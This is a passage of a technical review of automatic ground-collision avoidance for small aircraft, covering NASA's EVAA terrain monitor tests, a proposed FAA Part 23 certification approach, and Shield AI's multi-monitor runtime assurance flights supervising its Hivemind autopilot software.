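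One proposed alternative is to suppress activations within a set distance of the runway. This would remove many false alarms, but at 90 knots, a one-nautical-mile zone would leave an approaching aeroplane unprotected for its last 40 seconds. The zone also would not help pilots who use unrecorded airstrips. After one practice landing away from a runway, EVAA began activating as soon as the aeroplane took off.

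Some activations came from bad data. In one recording the altitude twice dropped almost to zero within seconds, although the aeroplane had not descended. Errors like this affected less than 1 percent of the runs, so they cannot explain activations in 34 percent of the segments. Position errors may have caused more activations, because they sometimes placed an aeroplane beside the runway while it was taking off or landing. The team still counted those activations as nuisances because the monitor would have had the wrong position in flight too.

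The recordings also contained no bank angles, so the team had to estimate them. In a level turn, bank angle φ depends on speed *v* and rate of turn ω:

tan φ = *v*ω / *g*.

At 90 knots, a turn of 3 degrees a second requires about 14 degrees of bank. If noisy position data make the turn appear twice as fast, the estimated bank rises to 26 degrees, and EVAA predicts its escapes from the wrong starting bank angle. The team smoothed the estimates to reduce this problem. The team had no wind data, so it used ground speed as airspeed.

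In the full version of EVAA, a false terrain alarm could also take control from a monitor that had detected a real hazard. That monitor could easily be the one for traffic, because most of the false alarms in the recordings occurred near airports, where other aircraft are most likely to be nearby.

### Blackbird's test flights

Blackbird reached a more favourable conclusion. Its team included test pilots and engineers who had worked on Auto GCAS for the F-16 and F-35. They connected the terrain monitor to a commercial cockpit display, autopilot and automatic throttle, and made 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes the aeroplane only as a research and development aircraft.

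LeClair and colleagues recreated terrain accidents from the files of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, and the system avoided the ground. These tests are useful because they were based on real accidents rather than invented ones. However, LeClair and colleagues do not say how many accidents they recreated or how close the aeroplane came to the ground.

The testers reported few nuisance activations in cruise, at 500 feet above the ground and around airports. They also found that a gentle recovery could work. With several escape directions to choose from, the Blackbird aeroplane seemed to need a much weaker pull than engineers had expected. The engineers had thought a civil system would need a hard pull, as on a fighter, to limit nuisance activations. Certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g, so a gentle recovery makes it more plausible to fit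 the system to existing aircraft.

The flights also exposed "critical deficiencies" in EVAA's software. LeClair and colleagues mention that system errors caused some activations or made the system perform poorly, but they leave the details to a separate technical report. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the faults affected one installation or the monitor's design.

### Why the two studies disagree about nuisances

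At Tulsa's rate of two activations an hour, Blackbird's pilots would have experienced about 120 in 61.3 hours. That is not a low number, so the difference between the two rates is too large to be chance.

Tulsa tested EVAA 3.3 R1, while Blackbird tested a different build called EVAA/MW 1.4. The labels follow different numbering schemes, so they do not show which version is newer or whether both handled runways the same way.

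The tuning probably differed too. Tulsa's simulated Cessna climbed better and turned more tightly than EVAA predicted, so the monitor would have triggered earlier than necessary. In most of the simulated recoveries the aeroplane cleared the ground by more than the 50-foot buffer, which also suggests early triggering. LeClair and colleagues do not describe how Blackbird tuned its predictions. In simulation, Tulsa also ran the monitor only once a second, which they say has historically been too slow to prevent nuisances.

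Flying style may explain more. The Van Nuys recordings include students who drifted off the centreline and repeated the same landing all afternoon. Blackbird's pilots were professionals flying planned tests. They also flew around airports, but a few careful approaches would trigger the monitor less often than hundreds of student landings.

The Blackbird team had live sensor data, while the Tulsa team had one broadcast position a second and had to estimate bank angles. The Tulsa team also counted almost every activation on an uneventful flight as a nuisance, whereas the Blackbird team judged nuisances by its pilots' opinions and the time left before a crash.

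Tulsa's result is the better guide to everyday flying because it covers 55 times as many hours and includes ordinary pilots, though Blackbird's is better evidence that a well-installed system can behave acceptably. Running Blackbird's software on the Van Nuys recordings would show how much of the difference between the two results came from the software.

### Keeping the monitor separate from the autopilot

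Blackbird's main task was to propose a way to certify such a system under Part 23, the FAA's rules for small aeroplanes. The proposal covers single-engine piston aircraft up to 6,000 pounds. The FAA published it but states it is not FAA policy.

The proposal begins with functional independence. The monitor would send requests to a certified autopilot, as a navigation system does, and the autopilot would keep its own limits. A fault in the monitor could then cause the wrong manoeuvre, but only at the autopilot's normal rates. It could not cause a hardover, in which a motor drives a control surface to its physical limit. The pilot could also disconnect the autopilot as usual.

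LeClair and colleagues argue that, because of this arrangement, the monitor's software needs only Level C assurance, two levels below the strictest. The earlier work on cheap autopilots required the strictest level for the monitor because it was the trusted part of the system. Here the trusted part is the autopilot, with the pilot as backup.

### How bad each failure would be

The proposal classifies failures by their effects:

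| Failure | Severity | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | Minor | 1 in 1,000 flight hours in cruise |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision | Hazardous | 1 in 100,000 hours in cruise, 1 in 10,000 near airports |
| Failure to clear the terrain | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000 |

An erroneous activation, unlike a nuisance, comes from a fault, such as a false mountain in the database. The proposal allows up to one nuisance in ten hours of continuous low flying in mountains. Even that limit is one-twentieth of the rate at Van Nuys, though most of the Van Nuys activations occurred near runways. Blackbird's flights were too few to test the limit for cruise. The team would have needed about 3,000 hours without a nuisance to show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor met it.

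The limit for failing to clear terrain is ambiguous. LeClair and colleagues give it per flight hour in one place, but elsewhere apply it to the system's attempts to avoid terrain. Only the per-attempt limit is useful, because an aeroplane with no protection would easily meet a limit of one crash in 1,000 flight hours. The per-attempt limit allows one failure in 1,000 attempts, and Tulsa's failure rate of 1.55 percent is about 15 times that.

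### When the system does more good than harm

The proposal also applies the risk ratio to terrain, separating the collisions that still happen by cause:

risk ratio = (*N* + *U* + *I*) / *W*,

where *W* is the number of collisions without the system. *N* counts those it was not designed to prevent, *U* those it tried and failed to prevent, and *I* those it caused. A ratio below one means that the system saves more aircraft than it destroys.

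Suppose 1,000 collisions would happen without the system, and the system isn't designed to prevent 50 of them. If it fails in 1.55 percent of the other 950, about 15 of those still happen, for a total of about 65. The risk ratio is then 0.065, and each collision the system causes adds 0.001.

The last term could easily dominate, because terrain accidents are so rare per flight hour. The proposal would allow one dangerous erroneous activation in 100,000 hours of cruise, while the system might prevent one fatal accident in 390,000 hours. For the ratio to stay below one, no more than about a quarter of those erroneous activations could end in a crash. Pilots would have to stop the others in time, which they could probably do on a clear day but would find much harder in cloud. A manufacturer therefore has to calculate the risk ratio as well as meet the limits in the table.

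LeClair and colleagues recommend running many simulations for this purpose, because flight tests alone are unlikely to find rare faults. Tulsa's method would be suitable if the team also ran each case without the monitor. The comparison would reveal any collisions the monitor caused.

### How much time the pilot has left

The proposal measures the urgency of an activation by the reaction-time margin, the time left to start a recovery that will still clear the ground. In US Air Force flight testing, a margin of more than eight seconds is routine and one below 2.5 seconds is high risk. LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable for the system to act with 4 to 10 seconds left when a civilian pilot is disoriented or unaware of the danger.

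Existing standards for terrain warnings are far less consistent. In cruise, they require a warning while the aeroplane can still clear the ground by 200 feet after a three-second delay. If it is descending at *s* feet a second, the margin in seconds is

*T* = 200/*s* + 3.

This gives nine seconds at 2,000 feet a minute and 51 seconds at 250 feet a minute, so at the slower rate the standard requires a warning long before most pilots would see any danger.

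| Descent rate | Latest permitted warning | Earliest permitted warning |
|---|---|---|
| 250 ft/min | 51 s | 137 s |
| 500 ft/min | 27 s | 77 s |
| 2,000 ft/min | 9 s | 31.5 s |
| 4,000 ft/min | 6 s | 23.5 s |

The upper limits are so high that every activation in Blackbird's flights passed, including the ones pilots called nuisances. A manufacturer could therefore meet the nuisance rules with a system that pilots would switch off.

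LeClair and colleagues would keep the clearances from these standards but drop most of the timing rules. In cruise, the system should not intervene at 500 feet or higher, and its recoveries should clear the ground by 200 feet. Around airports, those heights would drop to 250 and 100 feet. Tulsa counted any clearance above zero as a success, so an aeroplane that missed a ridge by ten feet would raise its protection rate but fail the proposed clearance requirement.

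A more immediate obstacle is that current autopilot manuals restrict use near the ground. In a Piper Cherokee, the pilot must disengage one common Garmin autopilot below 800 feet, or below 200 feet on an approach. The manufacturer set those limits during certification and could seek an exception for emergencies. Without an exception, the terrain monitor could not use the autopilot at the heights where it is most likely to be needed.

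## Shield AI's multi-monitor system for autonomous aircraft, from 2024

The FAA-sponsored teams tested only EVAA's terrain monitor. In autumn 2024 Shield AI, a US defence company, started a commercial project called Resilient Shield with Level 5 Autonomy Labs (L5A), the company Mark Skoog leads. As part of the project, a light aeroplane flew with terrain and traffic monitors together in November 2025.

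Shield AI makes drones and Hivemind, software that does a pilot's job. In February, Shield AI (2026) wrote that Hivemind can reroute around obstacles, work with other aircraft and respond to unexpected conditions. Its behaviour is therefore much harder to predict than that of the waypoint follower on NASA's 2017 drone.

Logan, a senior director of engineering at Shield AI, describes the new layer as multi-monitor runtime assurance (MM-RTA). It checks Hivemind's commands on their way to the flight control software and intervenes if the aircraft is heading for a collision. Shield AI wants to use it on everything from the smallest military drones to uncrewed jets that accompany fighters. At the same bank angle, a jet at 400 knots has 100 times the turning radius of a drone at 40 knots. The same logic could work for both, but each would need its own settings, as with iGCAS.

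Logan calls Resilient Shield internal research. Skoog told the Indiana television station WTWO that Shield AI, the FAA and L5A itself had funded L5A's projects. L5A does some of its testing at Terre Haute Regional Airport, both for Shield AI and for its own work on private aeroplanes. The FAA's funding shows that it is interested but doesn't mean it has approved anything.

### Familiar ideas, but possibly new code

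Skoog is a direct link between EVAA and MM-RTA, and design ideas carried over too. MM-RTA has the same authority over Hivemind that NASA planned to give EVAA's safety functions over learning software. Skoog had already used the name MM-RTA in a June 2017 NASA presentation, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development and Flight Demonstration Multi-Monitor Run Time Assurance Research Update*.

The terrain system that Skoog described to WTWO, with its stored database and predicted escapes, also resembles iGCAS.

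None of this establishes that Shield AI uses NASA's code, because engineers who know a design can write new code for it. Advisers spread ideas too. According to Leishman's *Jump Aero Welcomes Former NASA Autonomy Research Official Mark Skoog as Adviser*, Skoog also advises Jump Aero, which is developing an electric aircraft for emergency crews. Its founder cited Skoog's experience with runtime assurance.

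Logan writes that Shield AI and L5A teamed up to "define and build" the architecture. This suggests new software, though it could also mean a new framework around older modules. NASA expected to oversee the future availability of the EVAA code with the Defense Department and the FAA, so reusing it would normally require an agreement, but none with L5A or Shield AI is publicly known. New code might still need a licence, because the iGCAS patent covers a method as well as NASA's version of it.

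If L5A rewrote the terrain monitor, the University of Tulsa's protection rate applies to a different program, but if L5A reused NASA's version, the monitor may still have the faults that Blackbird found. Logan does not explain how MM-RTA chooses between monitors, so MM-RTA may not compare consequences as the Moral Compass does.

### From an alert to a takeover

Logan's account of the 2025 flights is the company's own, and it gives more detail about the first two tests than the third:

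| | June | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Cessna 170 | Believer, a small remote-control aircraft | Bearhawk 5 |
| Monitors | Terrain | Terrain | Terrain and traffic separation |
| Hazard | Simulated terrain | Simulated terrain | Not stated whether real or simulated |
| Hivemind in the loop | No | Yes | Not stated |
| System's role | Alerts only | Took control | Not stated |

In June, a small processor on the Cessna ran the terrain software and issued "Pull Up" alerts when it detected a simulated conflict. Logan says this validated the system's core safety logic. The test covered only threat detection, not the switch, the recovery manoeuvre or the return of control.

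The August test was the first Resilient Shield test with Hivemind in the loop. Hivemind planned waypoints and commands for heading, speed and altitude that took the Believer towards simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened to prevent the impact. Hivemind was a much more capable program than the one supervised in NASA's 2017 flights.

Logan does not say whether Hivemind had the terrain data. If it did not, the monitor caught an error caused by missing information rather than a planning mistake. That is still useful, but it is weaker evidence about faults inside the planner. It is also unclear whether this version of Hivemind used machine learning, since conventional software can plan waypoints.

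Hivemind ran on one computer and the open-source autopilot ArduPilot on another, but Logan does not say which computer ran the terrain monitor. If the monitor shared Hivemind's computer, the two were not fully independent, because a fault that froze the computer could have stopped both.

A simulated hill protects the aircraft but hides some errors. If the drone's satellite position fix is wrong by 50 feet, the drone may pass 50 feet closer to a real hillside than the software calculates, but a test with a simulated hill would not show the difference. It also cannot reveal a mistake in a real terrain map.

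### Traffic on the right

The Bearhawk 5 is a six-seat aeroplane that owners build from a kit. Flying's *Bearhawk Aircraft's Model 5 Makes First Flight* describes a 300-horsepower design for short backcountry runways. For the November tests, the Bearhawk carried the terrain monitor and a well-clear monitor, which keeps the aeroplane a comfortable distance from other aircraft. An ADS-B transceiver supplied the traffic data.

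The team flew four kinds of traffic encounter: one aircraft overtaking another, a head-on approach, a shallow crossing and a climb into traffic. Some give the monitor much less time to react than others. If the Bearhawk flew at 100 knots and the other aircraft at 120, starting 4,000 feet apart, they would meet in about 11 seconds head-on, but the other aircraft would need almost two minutes to catch up from behind. The shallow crossing is a useful test because the combined system on the F-16 had trouble with one.

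In another test, the Bearhawk had little room because of traffic to its right and terrain, and it avoided both with a climbing left turn. Logan does not give the terrain's exact position, so the aeroplane may have turned away from terrain ahead or climbed over terrain on its left.

Either way, the escape would not have stayed available for long. Suppose the Bearhawk is flying at 100 knots toward a ridge 3,000 feet ahead. A quarter-turn at 30 degrees of bank takes it about 1,530 feet closer to the ridge, so it has less than nine seconds to begin the turn, without allowing for delays or position errors. If the system waited ten seconds for the traffic to pass, the aircraft would no longer have room to turn left.

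The flight could therefore have tested whether the two monitors found a shared escape in time. To show that they did, Shield AI would need to publish when each monitor triggered and how close the aeroplane came to each hazard. Repeating the run without the traffic would also help. If the aeroplane then turned right, the traffic data must have changed the decision, but if it still turned left, the terrain monitor might have chosen that turn by itself.

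### Why the turn does not test a choice between harms

Suppose the software gives each manoeuvre *m* a terrain harm *E*ₜ(*m*) and a traffic harm *E*ₐ(*m*), then looks for the lowest weighted total:

*H*(*m*) = *w*ₜ*E*ₜ(*m*) + *w*ₐ*E*ₐ(*m*).

The climbing left turn avoids both hazards, so both harms and their total are zero. No manoeuvre can score lower, whatever positive weights the designer chooses. The left turn would still be acceptable if the designer weighted a near miss a thousand times more heavily than a crash into a mountain.

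A fixed ranking would produce the same result if the software searched for an escape that satisfied both monitors. The November flight therefore cannot show which rule MM-RTA uses or whether its weights are sensible.

The monitors on board also limited how difficult a choice the software could face. If it had needed to choose between keeping well clear of traffic and avoiding a mountain, the obvious answer would have been to give up the extra distance from traffic. A choice between two collisions requires an air-collision monitor, which Shield AI and L5A had yet to develop.

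With that monitor installed, engineers could safely create the harder case by simulating traffic on the right and terrain too high to climb over everywhere else, so that every manoeuvre ends in a simulated collision. They could then change one fact, such as whether the other aircraft carries people, and see whether the decision changes as the rules require.

### Air-collision plans and the 2026 record

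Logan describes two phases of work on air collisions. The first covers non-cooperative aircraft, late detections and unexpected manoeuvres, and needs a source of traffic data besides ADS-B. The second would connect MM-RTA to the collision-avoidance equipment that airliners already carry, to meet civil airspace requirements.

The second phase creates a new kind of conflict. Airliner equipment can coordinate an encounter by directing one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. If MM-RTA overrides the descent because of a ridge, both aircraft may climb, which would defeat the coordination that was keeping them apart even if the override is right for the terrain.

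Shield AI planned to put MM-RTA in its software development kit by mid-2026, so that customers could add it to their own aircraft. Logan wrote that customers would be able to integrate "certified safety assurance", but named no certificate or regulator. In the same post, Logan described the software as still in development to meet assurance standards.

It is unclear whether Shield AI met that date. No public report of a release, an air-collision flight or a certification decision has been found, and none of the nine headlines in Shield AI's *Newsroom* from 16 July to 1 September 2026 mentions MM-RTA or Resilient Shield. The company could have released the system without a separate announcement, and military customers may not publish their safety approvals.

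One headline reports that Shield AI's V-BAT drone received approval in July under a European method for assessing the risk of drone operations. That approval concerns how an operator may fly the V-BAT, and the headline does not connect it with MM-RTA.

Shield AI's *Hivemind Solutions*, a page about its custom work for aircraft makers, lists runtime assurance components under "Certification" and cites ASTM F3269-21. The page is evidence that Shield AI offers these components, but not that a regulator has accepted them.

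Shield AI's agreement with Honeywell Aerospace, which makes certified avionics, is the clearest sign that the work is unfinished. Shield AI (2026) announced the agreement in July and called certification and trust the central challenge for mission autonomy. Honeywell will build a "trusted autonomy software stack" using Shield AI's development kit and Honeywell's own avionics, navigation and sensors. The announcement does not mention MM-RTA, so it is unclear whether Honeywell's work would use it, replace it or run alongside it.

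By October, Shield AI said Hivemind had helped Honeywell achieve autonomous flight in six weeks, down from 54 (Terrill, 2026, *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*). This claim is about development speed, not safety. If engineers add MM-RTA to an aircraft on a six-week schedule, they will have little time to measure how the aircraft performs escape maneuvers.

L5A's tests in Indiana may eventually include a real obstacle. Elliot Abel, who supplies aeroplanes for the tests, told WTWO that the group wanted to use the station's transmitter tower, with extra clearance to keep the flights legal and safe. Flights near it would test whether the database and the aircraft's position match a physical structure. The group expected testing to continue for another couple of years.
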